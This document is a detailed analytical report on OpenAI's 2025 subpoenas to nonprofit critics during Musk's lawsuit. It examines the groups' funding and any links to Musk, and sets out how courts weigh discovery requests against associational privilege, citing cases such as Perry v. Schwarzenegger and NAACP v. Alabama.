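On the evening of 19 August 2025, Johnston was away in California when his roommate texted him that a man was at their door with legal documents. Field (2025) reported in The Verge article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for the Midas Project and one for him personally.

OpenAI asked whether Musk had funded the group. As with Encode, it also asked for every source of funding, with dates and amounts, and for all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that the demand included communications with journalists. In a later interview quoted in Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston said OpenAI had wanted to know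 about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to, and what it had told the former employees.

The Midas Project's main work was a dossier on OpenAI's structure, so the request for documents about that structure covered nearly everything the group had. This included Johnston's notes of confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and private information about people who had signed an open letter, organised by the group, asking OpenAI to explain the restructuring. More than 10,000 people had signed the letter, some of them former OpenAI employees.

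If Johnston had complied in full, OpenAI would have learned which of its former staff had helped a critic and what they had said. Some of them may have left under the old exit agreements. Even with those agreements gone, a former employee may still own OpenAI shares or hope to work for one of its partners, and so have good reason to keep such a conversation private. People are also less likely to talk to a watchdog after seeing it hand over its notes.

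OpenAI could argue that it had some reason to ask about former employees, since twelve of them had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit that April. But those twelve had acted publicly, and OpenAI could have limited its request to communications involving Musk or his representatives.

Kwon justified the subpoena to Encode mainly by pointing to its brief in the case. He gave a weaker explanation for the other groups, saying that they too had seemed to oppose the restructuring and that Musk could in theory be backing them. He wrote that the Midas Project in particular had "suddenly" appeared around the time Musk sued, which raised "transparency questions".

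Johnston replied on X that the group was 19 months old, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would gladly have said so if OpenAI had asked. The group's age roughly supports Kwon on the timing, since 19 months before October 2025 was March 2024, and Musk first sued at the end of February 2024. But a front that Musk had set up to attack OpenAI would have had little reason to begin with a major campaign against Cognition.

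Johnston found a lawyer and talked to other recipients about the requests. He learned that lawyers considered the requests unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. As of October 2025, he had not handed over the full set of documents. Because of the dispute, however, insurers refused to cover the group.

### Who paid for the two groups

Johnston told Field that OpenAI could have looked up the Midas Project's tax return and seen that the group took in less than $75,000 in 2024. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," he said. The $75,000 figure is about 0.2 percent of what Musk gave OpenAI in its early years.

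The figure rules out large gifts up to the end of 2024, but not small ones, and it doesn't cover 2025, when the group produced the Files and ran the open letter. Other evidence partly fills that gap. Near the end of 2024, Johnston appealed for money on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. In the appeal, *The Midas Project*, he wrote that the group had done its work since the summer, including a petition against OpenAI, on less than $25,000, and had about $50,000 in cash and pending grants. Another $30,000 would let him hire a second full-time employee. He was still the only one when the subpoenas came the following August, though a secret backer as rich as Musk would presumably have paid for another.

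The appeal also suggests why the group had little money. Johnston wrote that the group had received feedback that some institutional funders would find such adversarial work hard to support because of the legal and reputational risk. Most of its funding had come from individual donors.

The group's treatment of xAI is further evidence against the charge. Johnston reminded Kwon that the Midas Project had said Musk's company was run so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". The group also tracks whether sixteen technology companies, including xAI, have kept a safety pledge they made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. It would be strange for Musk to pay someone to tell the public that his company was worse than the one he was suing, even if a front might criticise its backer a little for appearances. This and the group's budget make it very unlikely that he was funding it.

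By late 2024, the Midas Project's largest recorded institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports Encode. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) identifies the donor as Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who helped create Skype. Tallinn was also one of Anthropic's most important early backers, and MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) records his role in its first large round of investment. If the $31,000 arrived in 2024, it made up more than 40 percent of the group's income that year.

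So a major investor in one of OpenAI's competitors paid a substantial share of the costs of one of OpenAI's critics. Unless he had already sold his shares, he stood to gain if OpenAI lost ground to Anthropic. Still, the details don't look like a plan to build a front. The fund published the grant, and a panel of outside evaluators recommended the amounts, although Tallinn could adjust them at the end. The Midas Project got less than 0.2 percent of a round worth about $19 million, and about a fifth of what Johnston had asked for. Tallinn also doesn't seem to have funded the group regularly, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which covers most of the following year's grants, doesn't list it.

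The Midas Project's current funders are mostly unknown. The group says on its website that it relies on donations from the public and unpaid volunteers, but it does not name any donors. One supporter's joint appeal for the Midas Project and another subpoenaed group had raised $490 from five people.

The Tech Oversight Project has much more money than the Midas Project. Grantable's *The Tech Oversight Project*, which draws on the group's 2024 tax filing, lists three full-time staff with combined pay of about $493,000, more than six times the Midas Project's entire income that year. InfluenceWatch, a site run by conservative critics of such groups, names two funders: Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, whose leader, Chris Hughes, co-founded Facebook. Omidyar Network's own list of grants confirms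 its support, with $150,000 for Tech Oversight approved on 1 December 2023. That would have covered less than a third of those three salaries for a year, so the group must have had other large donors.

Omidyar Network also holds, or at least held, a stake in Anthropic. In April 2024, it announced that it had bought just under 50,000 shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX (Omidyar Network, 2024), for $1.5 million according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. The announcement praised Anthropic's commitment to safety and contrasted the company with "the governance failures at OpenAI". Omidyar's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, said that he was "under no illusions" about how much influence the stake would bring. Omidyar had approved its grant to Tech Oversight four months before it announced the purchase, and a year and a half before the Files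 appeared. The purchase shows that Omidyar preferred Anthropic to OpenAI, but there is no sign that it asked Tech Oversight to act on that preference.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's lawyer, had wanted to know whether the critics' backers held shares in competitors. Each of these groups had at least one funder that had bought shares in Anthropic. OpenAI did not need a subpoena to find this out, much less the names of Johnston's confidential sources, because the funders had published the grants and the investments were public knowledge.

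The choice of target is also odd if OpenAI's aim was to find a rich backer behind the Files. Tech Oversight had published the same report and had a far larger budget, most of it from donors it had not named, yet as of October 2025 it had not reported receiving a subpoena. OpenAI may have chosen the Midas Project because it had organised the open letter, or because it was new.

Both groups have continued their criticism and now accuse others of hidden backing themselves. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026) attacked Build American AI for paying social media influencers to promote the industry's views without disclosing who funded the advertisements. Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates). The Tech Oversight Project described the network's backers as OpenAI,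 the data company Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The complaint is reasonable, since viewers should know who is paying to persuade them, but it would be more persuasive if both watchdogs published full lists of their own large donors.

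## Four other subpoenaed groups and the search for a tie to Musk

OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit critics by mid-October 2025, including Encode and the Midas Project, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The other five known by then were the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. OpenAI also complained to a California regulator about the coalition. The real number of subpoenaed groups may be higher, since the count includes only those that came forward.

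Field found that many of the subpoenas, like those two, combined broad demands about funders and the restructuring with questions about Musk. Of the San Francisco Foundation, LASST, Ekō and the Future of Life Institute, only the Future of Life Institute is known to have taken money from Musk, and his best-known gift to it came before OpenAI existed.

### The San Francisco Foundation

The San Francisco Foundation, founded in 1948, is a community foundation, which pools gifts from many donors and makes grants to charities in its region. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, argued that OpenAI was in effect one of the largest nonprofits in history and that the public owned its assets. The foundation wanted California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect those assets through independent governance, and it questioned how much equity the nonprofit would get.

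In the 1990s, when Blue Cross of California became a for-profit insurer, state regulators made it give more than $3 billion to two new health foundations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that OpenAI's structure reminds Bell and others of such health-care conversions. A foundation that remembered them had reason to ask what OpenAI's charity would receive, without any prompting from Musk.

In April 2025 a coalition of California nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, including the San Francisco Foundation, petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers answered on 15 May, three months before the first known subpoenas. Their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) says that the company's most powerful detractors, including Musk, had "sponsored a false narrative" for commercial gain. It adds that the petition's legal positions "echo those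 of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall".

The letter does not accuse the petitioners of working for Musk, and it praises the work of civic organizations. But Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition, complained to the journalist Garrison Lovely that OpenAI was "now implying that we are working with Musk". Lovely's article, *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, notes that OpenAI was at the same time emailing the coalition's members to offer a partnership based on trust and shared goals.

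OpenAI objected to claims that it had breached a charitable trust and violated the terms of its tax exemption. These are the obvious claims for anyone to make against a charity that seems to be giving up its assets, so different critics could easily arrive at the same ones.

Bell told Field that, months before the subpoena, the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives to ask about the restructuring. She said that they didn't answer its questions, but that the foundation told them it had no relationship with Musk, "financial or otherwise" in Field's paraphrase. OpenAI then asked again about ties to Musk in its subpoena, along with questions about Zuckerberg and Meta, and demanded everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance. Bell called this a "fishing expedition" for the foundation's strategy.

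OpenAI was entitled to doubt an informal denial, and a formal answer would have been harder to retract. That justifies its questions about Musk and Meta, but not the rest of what it demanded. The Decoder reported that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's lawyer, said critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". That complaint looks unfair, because the foundation had already given a direct answer, at least about Musk.

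The coalition, now called EyesOnOpenAI, used evidence from Musk's trial to ask Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). After the jury rejected Musk's claims, the coalition wrote to Bonta again, asking him to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras and to obtain documents about possible conflicts of interest, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported. The second letter shows that the coalition had aims of its own that did not depend on Musk winning, though it doesn't rule out a connection, since he would presumably welcome any trouble for OpenAI. The coalition could also use what his lawyers had uncovered without talking to them, because the evidence was public.

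### Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

LASST is a small legal nonprofit led by Tyler Whitmer, a former commercial litigator. Whitmer also helped run the campaign behind Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), in which legal scholars, AI experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring. The letter argues that OpenAI's legal purpose is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI.

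Whitmer's own objection was about enforcement. If a charity abandons its mission, a state attorney general can take it to court. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, that job falls mainly to shareholders, who may be happy to put profit ahead of the mission. Lovely reported that legal scholars could not find any case in which a court had held such a corporation liable for failing to pursue its public benefit. Whitmer was glad that the nonprofit could hire and fire the new company's directors, but thought this "a far cry" from the direct control it had before.

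Not for Private Gain had also denied any link to Musk before the subpoenas went out. Responding to OpenAI's May letter, it told Lovely that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had "received no funding from OpenAI competitors, including Elon Musk". OpenAI may not have seen this statement, since it was made to a journalist, and it covered the campaign's funding, which may differ from LASST's.

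According to Field, OpenAI's subpoena to LASST demanded all its documents and communications about two California bills: SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, and AB 501, which might have barred the restructuring. AB 501 at least concerned the restructuring, which Musk was suing to stop. SB 1047 concerned the safety of powerful models and had been vetoed most of a year earlier. Musk had publicly endorsed it, but that is a weak connection, and OpenAI could have asked only for messages involving him.

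Kwon had published the subpoena to the Midas Project partly to show that it didn't mention SB 53, and he insisted that OpenAI's inquiries were not about regulation. But counting the subpoena to LASST, OpenAI had asked critics about at least three California bills, which is hard to explain as one badly drafted request.

### Ekō

Ekō, formerly called SumOfUs, is an international group that campaigns against large companies, mostly through petitions and investigations. It opposed OpenAI's restructuring but had also campaigned against Musk. In February 2025, the month of his bid for OpenAI, Ekō reported that Meta and Musk's social network X had approved test advertisements containing violent hate speech shortly before Germany's federal election.

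Ekō was publicly embarrassing both Musk and Zuckerberg in the same month that Musk was seeking Zuckerberg's help to buy OpenAI. There seems to be no record of Ekō and OpenAI discussing Musk before the subpoena, but OpenAI could have learned how the group treated him from its public actions. Of the four groups, Ekō is probably the least plausible front for Musk.

### The Future of Life Institute

OpenAI had much better grounds for asking about the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology and is led by the physicist Max Tegmark. In January 2015, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, most of which it granted to outside researchers. He also became one of its outside advisers. In March 2023, he backed the institute's open letter calling for a pause, and OpenAI cites that call against him in its counterclaims.

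The financial connection continued after 2015. In early 2023, the European Union's lobbyist register still listed the Musk Foundation as one of the institute's main funders. It does not seem to be publicly known whether Musk has given anything since he first sued OpenAI in February 2024, the period that would matter most.

The 2015 gift is weak evidence about the present dispute. Musk made it eleven months before OpenAI was founded, so he can't have meant it to pay for attacks on OpenAI. He later gave OpenAI itself almost four times as much. By 2021 the institute also had a far larger donor in Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it tokens worth about $665 million at the time.

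OpenAI seems to have suspected that the institute was a channel for Musk's money or influence, and named it alongside him in the requests to Calvin that thezvi reproduces. But Buterin's gift to the institute was more than a thousand times the size of the institute's grant to Encode, so the institute could easily have made that grant without Musk's help.

The institute has also criticized Musk's company. In July 2025, its *AI Safety Index*, which grades AI developers, gave OpenAI a C and xAI a D. One of the institute's founders is Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor whose fund supported the Midas Project. If OpenAI wanted to find a commercial interest behind the institute, he was a better lead. His role was also public knowledge, and it linked the institute to Anthropic rather than to Musk.

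Tegmark received a subpoena in August 2025 and the institute received one on 2 October, Field reported. Anthony Aguirre, another founder of the institute, said that both were "quite broad", like those sent to Encode and others. Eight days after the institute received its subpoena, Kwon announced that discovery was closed. OpenAI therefore made its formal request very late if it considered the institute an important link to Musk.

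### Opposition as a reason to ask

Encode's brief could not explain the subpoenas to groups that had taken no part in Musk's lawsuit. For those, Kwon relied on his second explanation. He said that after Musk sued, several organizations, "some of them suddenly newly formed", had "joined in and ran campaigns backing his opposition" to the restructuring.

The timing is real but has a simpler cause. News of the restructuring came out soon after Musk filed his federal suit, so nobody could have campaigned against the plan much earlier. Calling it "his opposition" also assumes that Musk was leading and the nonprofits were following, which is what OpenAI was trying to find out. The San Francisco Foundation, Ekō and the Future of Life Institute were not "newly formed", since all three predate Musk's quarrel with OpenAI.

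Kwon's reason would also have applied to far more than seven groups. The California coalition alone had more than 50 members. OpenAI may have picked the most prominent critics, or those it thought most likely to have talked to Musk, but Kwon did not say how it chose.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that this approach might be appropriate in litigation between "behemoths like X and OpenAI" but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. But most of the burden came from the demands that went beyond Musk, and Kwon gave no reason for those in his explanation.

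### Musk's approach to Zuckerberg

OpenAI's best evidence is that Musk himself had privately tried to bring another competitor into his fight with the company. On 3 February 2025, a week before the $97.4 billion bid, Zuckerberg texted Musk to praise his work at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and to offer help. Musk replied by asking whether Zuckerberg would consider joining him and several others in a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property. Zuckerberg suggested discussing it "live", and Musk said he would call the next day. The messages became public in March 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*).

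OpenAI had learned of the approach earlier from Musk's sworn answers, according to CTV News. The company told the court about it on 21 August 2025, around the time the first known subpoenas went out. This makes its questions to nonprofits about Meta and Zuckerberg look less random than they did to some recipients.

Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent for the bid. *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that Meta told the court its documents could therefore hold "no evidence of 'coordination' with Musk". That doesn't follow, because a company can decline to invest in a bid and still help in other ways. Meta certainly opposed the restructuring, and in December 2024 it had sent Bonta a letter asking him to stop it, according to The Decoder, which cited The Wall Street Journal.

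Musk's lawyers later gave another reason for suspicion when they tried to keep his private exchanges with Zuckerberg out of the trial. They said the messages discussed Musk's political activity "and this lawsuit", which meant that the owner of one OpenAI competitor had discussed a lawsuit against OpenAI with the head of another. The lawyers argued that the exchanges had nothing to do with Musk's claims and would only prejudice the jury against him.

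There may also be fewer written records than one would expect. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Musk's side had explained its lack of documents about the bid by saying its communications were mostly oral. OpenAI's lawyers replied that this made it more important to question Musk and the other bidders under oath. Their point also applies to the nonprofits, because if Musk preferred to arrange things by telephone, a search for messages could miss an agreement with a critic. A search for payments would be less likely to miss one, since payments leave records even when the people involved write nothing down.

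OpenAI got another chance to explore the bid at the trial. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, reports that Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination on 30 April 2026 and accidentally opened the way to potentially damaging evidence about the bid. No report of the trial seems to mention evidence that Musk or his fellow bidders had paid or directed any of the subpoenaed nonprofits.

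### The investigators

The best evidence that Musk used other people against OpenAI appeared in April 2026, when The New Yorker reported that he had hired investigators to research Altman. According to Russell's summary in the Sacramento Bee article *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*, the investigators tracked Altman's flights and the parties he attended, and pursued rumours about his private life. Kwon wrote that Musk was directing the spread of "false and wholly unfounded allegations" in the press.

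On the day the story appeared, Kwon wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to investigate Musk and his associates for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). He also accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding against OpenAI. Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter, but neither state seems to have announced an investigation.

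If The New Yorker's report is right, Musk was willing to pay people to damage OpenAI's chief executive while staying in the background, which makes it somewhat more believable that he would also pay a nonprofit. Together with the approach to Zuckerberg, his lawsuits and the constant attacks he posted on X, this gave OpenAI good reason to look for hidden allies. The report can't have prompted the subpoenas, though, because it came out months later.

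But the investigators collected material about one man's private life to be passed around quietly, which looks very different from the nonprofits' work. The San Francisco Foundation and Not for Private Gain wrote open letters about charity law under their own names. Musk owns a social network and employs his own lawyers, so he would not have gained much by secretly paying others to make a legal argument he was already making in court.

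Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, was amused by the idea that Musk funds AI safety nonprofits, because he considers the Musk Foundation "notoriously tightfisted". But Musk has funded at least one, the Future of Life Institute.

By April 2026, OpenAI had questioned Musk under oath, received documents from him and xAI about the bid, and subpoenaed at least seven of its critics. If it had found that he was paying one of them, Kwon's letter asking two attorneys general to investigate Musk's "associates" would have been a natural place to mention it. Neither Russell nor Bloomberg Law reports such a claim in the letter. Court rules can restrict what a company does with evidence from discovery, so the omission is not conclusive.

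### Unproven and disproved

The San Francisco Foundation, Ekō and the Future of Life Institute all existed before OpenAI did, so Musk can't have created them to attack it. LASST, the fourth group, is newer than OpenAI, but nothing suggests that Musk helped found it.

The evidence on funding is less clear. Musk has given money to the Future of Life Institute, but it is not known whether he has done so since he went to court. The San Francisco Foundation denies any financial relationship with him, and Not for Private Gain denies taking his money. No public evidence contradicts either group, but no outsider has checked their accounts. The evidence against Musk's involvement with Ekō is its record of attacking him, which makes secret funding very unlikely but does not disprove it.

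No public evidence shows that Musk directed or planned any of the four groups' work against the restructuring. This absence means more than it would if only journalists had looked, because OpenAI could demand documents and had a strong motive to publicise anything it found. But its search was incomplete, because Encode gave it no documents and Johnston withheld much of what it wanted from the Midas Project. OpenAI had good reason to ask only whether Musk was coordinating the groups' work, and it may have made that harder to find out by requesting so much that critics could reasonably refuse.

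## What courts allow a company to demand from its critics

No court seems to have ruled on OpenAI's subpoenas to its nonprofit critics. A lawyer in a federal case can issue a subpoena without a judge's permission, and a judge reviews it only if one side asks. So Kwon could call the subpoenas routine, and Calvin could say that OpenAI "had no legal right" to his messages, without either having to defend his view in court. Under the rules a judge would have applied, OpenAI had a fair claim to know whether Musk was paying a critic, a weak claim to a full list of donors, and almost no claim to Encode's messages about SB 53.

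### Relevance and burden

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To decide what is proportional, a judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources, who can most easily get the information, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit.

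Courts don't require much to find material relevant in discovery. *Agrawal v. Musk*, an order from the same federal court in a separate dispute about Musk's phone, notes that courts usually treat discovery broadly and that the material need not be admissible at trial. But the order also requires a party seeking to compel production to show first that its request is relevant and proportional. In January 2026, OpenAI itself objected when Musk's companies asked the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas to compel discovery in their antitrust suit. That court's *Order* (2026) sets out the same two requirements.

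Rule 45, which governs subpoenas, gives people outside the lawsuit extra protection. Whoever issues a subpoena must take reasonable steps to avoid putting undue burden or expense on the recipient. A judge can also refuse a request when the same information is available from a more convenient source, which in this case was Musk.

Lawyers disagreed about whether Musk's funding of nonprofits was relevant. Grimmelmann, the Cornell professor, told Field it was "really hard" to see how it would be, especially when the suspected links were so speculative. But Page, the former litigator who had campaigned against the restructuring, wrote in a thread that thezvi reproduces that OpenAI's counterclaims accused Musk of harassment, so the company had a right to information about it from outsiders, as long as its requests were narrow and well-founded.

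Page seems to be right about the counterclaims as OpenAI wrote them. They describe a campaign by Musk through the press, the courts and the state attorneys general, and secretly paying charities to petition those attorneys general would have been part of it. But *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025) describes the counterclaims that survived in August as resting on Musk's decision to publicise his offer for the nonprofit's assets. A gift from Musk to a small watchdog would reveal little about whether that offer was a sham.

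### How a recipient can refuse

A nonprofit that receives a subpoena for documents normally has 14 days to send the other side a written objection, or less if the documents are due sooner. The objection doesn't need a judge's approval, and it suspends the duty to produce whatever it covers. The lawyers then usually negotiate, as Kwon said, and often settle on a narrower request. If they can't agree, the side that wants the documents must ask a court to compel production. If it never does, the recipient can withhold them.

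The recipient can also go to court itself and file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The judge must do so if the subpoena imposes an undue burden or demands privileged material. This costs more but produces a ruling. The motion goes to the court where the recipient would have to comply, so a dispute over Johnston's papers would probably have begun in Oklahoma, where he lived, before a judge who had no part in Musk's case. If the recipient ignores the subpoena, it may lose the right to object, and a judge can hold it in contempt.

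Encode objected, and by Calvin's account OpenAI never replied, which under Rule 45 was enough to end the matter. OpenAI therefore risked very little by asking for too much. A judge can order a party to pay the recipient's legal fees for imposing an undue burden, but only if someone brings the dispute to court.

OpenAI did go to court over its subpoena to Meta. TechCrunch's *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid* reports that OpenAI served the subpoena in June 2025, Meta objected in July, and OpenAI asked for a court order in August. Meta replied that its communications about OpenAI's restructuring, "even as narrowed", were not relevant to the case, according to StratNews Global. The nonprofits had the same objection to a very similar demand, and most had a stronger case than Meta, because Meta is a competitor and Musk had approached its chief executive about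 his bid.

### The rulings of August 2025

The timing of the subpoenas weakened OpenAI's position. *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk* (Belanger, 2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims go forward on 12 August 2025 but postponed them until after a first phase of the trial on Musk's own claims, because they concerned later events. A week later, a man brought Johnston's subpoenas to his door. By then, the counterclaims, OpenAI's best reason for asking about Musk's allies, were no longer part of the phase the lawyers were preparing for.

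OpenAI could still have argued that hidden payments would damage Musk's credibility as a witness, or that it needed to collect the evidence while it had the chance. But the judge had also struck out several of its defences that July, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. Rule 26 ties relevance to the claims and defences in the case, so removing any of them can narrow what a party may seek in discovery.

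Later in August, the court grew less willing to allow OpenAI's inquiries into Musk's bid. It had at first allowed discovery about his attempts to acquire OpenAI and his past plans for the company. Field reports that it then said it was reconsidering, because of "the discovery and potential discovery that OpenAI is attempting to drive through this opening". On 29 August a magistrate judge, who handles disputes over evidence before trial, blocked further discovery on the bid. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that the judge found that questions about the offer, and about any part Meta and Zuckerberg had played in it, "must wait". The ruling left OpenAI free to ask again once the counterclaims came up.

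The news reports don't support reading this as a ruling on the nonprofits' subpoenas, as some commentators have. thezvi, for example, tells Kwon that the judge "admonished" OpenAI for going far beyond the question of whether Encode was working with a competitor. TRT World's *Musk seeks to block OpenAI from accessing Meta docs* (2025), a Reuters story from two days before the ruling, describes an argument about Meta's documents and about questioning Musk, an xAI representative and the other bidders under oath. It mentions no nonprofit. The phrase "potential discovery" is broad enough to include subpoenas to outsiders, but nobody seems to have published a passage in which the court names Encode or any other critic. Calvin was more careful than thezvi, saying that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI "more broadly" for its conduct in discovery.

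The ruling affected the nonprofits indirectly. OpenAI had asked Calvin for documents about the same bid and about contacts with Meta and Zuckerberg. If OpenAI could not yet get such documents from Meta, it had little chance of getting them from a group with three employees. OpenAI had also defended its requests about the bid by telling the court that they would "span weeks, not years", which would have been hard to say of a demand for every document about OpenAI's governance. So even if OpenAI expected to find something in Encode's files, it had good reason not to challenge the group's objection.

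### Associational privilege

Courts can reject even a relevant request if it would expose a group's members, donors or internal discussions. This protection, called associational privilege, goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama was trying to expel the civil rights organisation from the state, and a state court ordered it to hand over its membership lists. The NAACP refused, and the court fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP, which had shown that members whose names became known had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. Fewer people will join an unpopular cause if doing so exposes them to reprisals, so even without banning a group, a state can weaken it by forcing it to disclose its members.

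The Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2021 in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, when it struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the attorney general. In both cases, a government wanted the names. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, Judge Fisher dealt with a demand from private litigants, which is much closer to OpenAI's. Two same-sex couples had sued to overturn Proposition 8, the ballot measure that restricted marriage in California to a man and a woman. They asked the measure's official sponsors for their internal messages about campaign strategy and advertising.

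Under the test the Ninth Circuit set out in January 2010, a group must first show that disclosure would probably lead to harassment, drive members away, discourage new ones or otherwise inhibit its work. Sworn statements from people involved can be enough. The side that wants the documents must then show that they are "highly relevant" to a claim or defence, a stricter standard than Rule 26. It must also show that its request is carefully tailored and that it can't get the information elsewhere.

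The couples lost, although they had a good argument that what they requested was relevant. They wanted to prove that hostility towards gay people motivated Proposition 8, and FindLaw explains that the measure's purpose was a real issue in their constitutional challenge.

The privilege is narrower than this result suggests. *Perry et al v. Schwarzenegger et al*, a March 2010 order in the same case, quotes the Ninth Circuit as limiting the privilege to "private, internal campaign communications" about strategy and messages, among the core group who devise them. The order concerned organisations that had campaigned against Proposition 8 and, like OpenAI's critics, were not parties to the lawsuit. The trial court told them to produce documents, reasoning that messages between separate organisations had no protection.

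Two of the organisations appealed. The Ninth Circuit dismissed their appeal on procedural grounds in April 2010, but explained that a core group can include people from more than one organisation. The ACLU of Northern California called this an important victory for coalition partners, then turned over documents anyway so that the judge could proceed to decide the case.

A more recent Supreme Court decision strengthens the argument that a demand for donors' names does harm even if nobody enforces it. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed records, including donor lists, from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centres. *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court unanimously held on 29 April 2026 that the subpoena itself had injured the network, because it would deter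 donors. The network could therefore go to federal court without waiting for a state court to order it to comply (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) reports that the justices found a likely First Amendment violation, but the two law firms describe a ruling about whether the network had suffered an injury that let it sue.

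First Choice does not settle what OpenAI could demand. It came eight months after the subpoenas and concerned a state official, who can threaten a charity in ways that a private company can't. The nonprofits could also already ask a federal court to quash the subpoenas. The court's reasoning still undermines part of Kwon's defence. He said that groups with no relevant information could simply say so, but a donor who hears that a company has demanded every donor's name may stop giving before the group answers.

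### Three requests under the *Perry* test

OpenAI's request for records of any funding from Musk would have had the best chance in court. Encode and Johnston had both said publicly that Musk gave them nothing, so a formal answer seems unlikely to have frightened off their supporters. A group that had taken his money would have had more to lose by answering. OpenAI could argue that the request covered only one donor, who was suing it, and that his payments were relevant to its account of a harassment campaign. Its argument was weaker because it could ask Musk for the same records and because the court had postponed the counterclaims. A judge would probably have allowed the request in the later phase of the case, but might have refused it in August 2025.

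The request for all donors is much closer to the facts of *NAACP v. Alabama*. Encode could have produced statements from donors who work at AI companies and did not want their employers to know. OpenAI's best argument is that a full list might expose an intermediary, but at most a few entries would be relevant to that. A judge applying *Perry* would probably have wanted something narrower, such as a sworn statement about whether any donor had passed along Musk's money.

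OpenAI could also have offered to let only its outside lawyers see the names. The Ninth Circuit said in *Perry* that such an arrangement can reduce the harm but does not necessarily cure it. It would have helped here because OpenAI's own employees had the most to fear, but they would have had to trust lawyers OpenAI was paying.

The request for all communications about SB 53 would have failed, partly because of privilege and partly because of relevance. *Perry* protects private discussions like Encode's about how to pass the bill, and after the April 2010 ruling it probably also protects Encode's discussions with the bill's other sponsors. Calvin's messages to legislators and students are harder to bring under the privilege, because those people were not necessarily part of the group that planned the campaign. But OpenAI would still have had to show that the messages were relevant, and its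 lawsuit was not about SB 53. The couples in *Perry* could not get a campaign's strategy messages even though the purpose of that campaign's measure was at issue in their case. OpenAI had no similar argument for relevance, except for messages that involved Musk.

Associational privilege is a weak basis for withholding Johnston's notes of his conversations with former OpenAI employees, because these sources were not members of the Midas Project or donors to it. He might have had a stronger claim to the separate protection that courts give to journalists' confidential sources, if a judge had accepted that compiling the Files was similar to journalism.

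### Chevron and Amazon Watch

The oil company Chevron had more reason to suspect Amazon Watch than OpenAI had to suspect its critics. In 2011, Chevron sued Steven Donziger, an American lawyer, in New York, accusing him of using fraud to win a multibillion-dollar pollution judgment against it in Ecuador. Amazon Watch, a California environmental group, had openly campaigned alongside the Ecuadorian plaintiffs, and Chevron alleged that the group had taken part in the fraud. The company subpoenaed the group's documents about the campaign.

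In April 2013 a magistrate judge in the Northern District of California, the federal court that later heard Musk's case, quashed Chevron's subpoena on First Amendment grounds. The following year, a judge in New York found that Donziger, Chevron's main opponent, had obtained the judgment by fraud. Chevron's claims about Donziger were largely correct, but it still had no right to search the files of an advocacy group that had supported his side.

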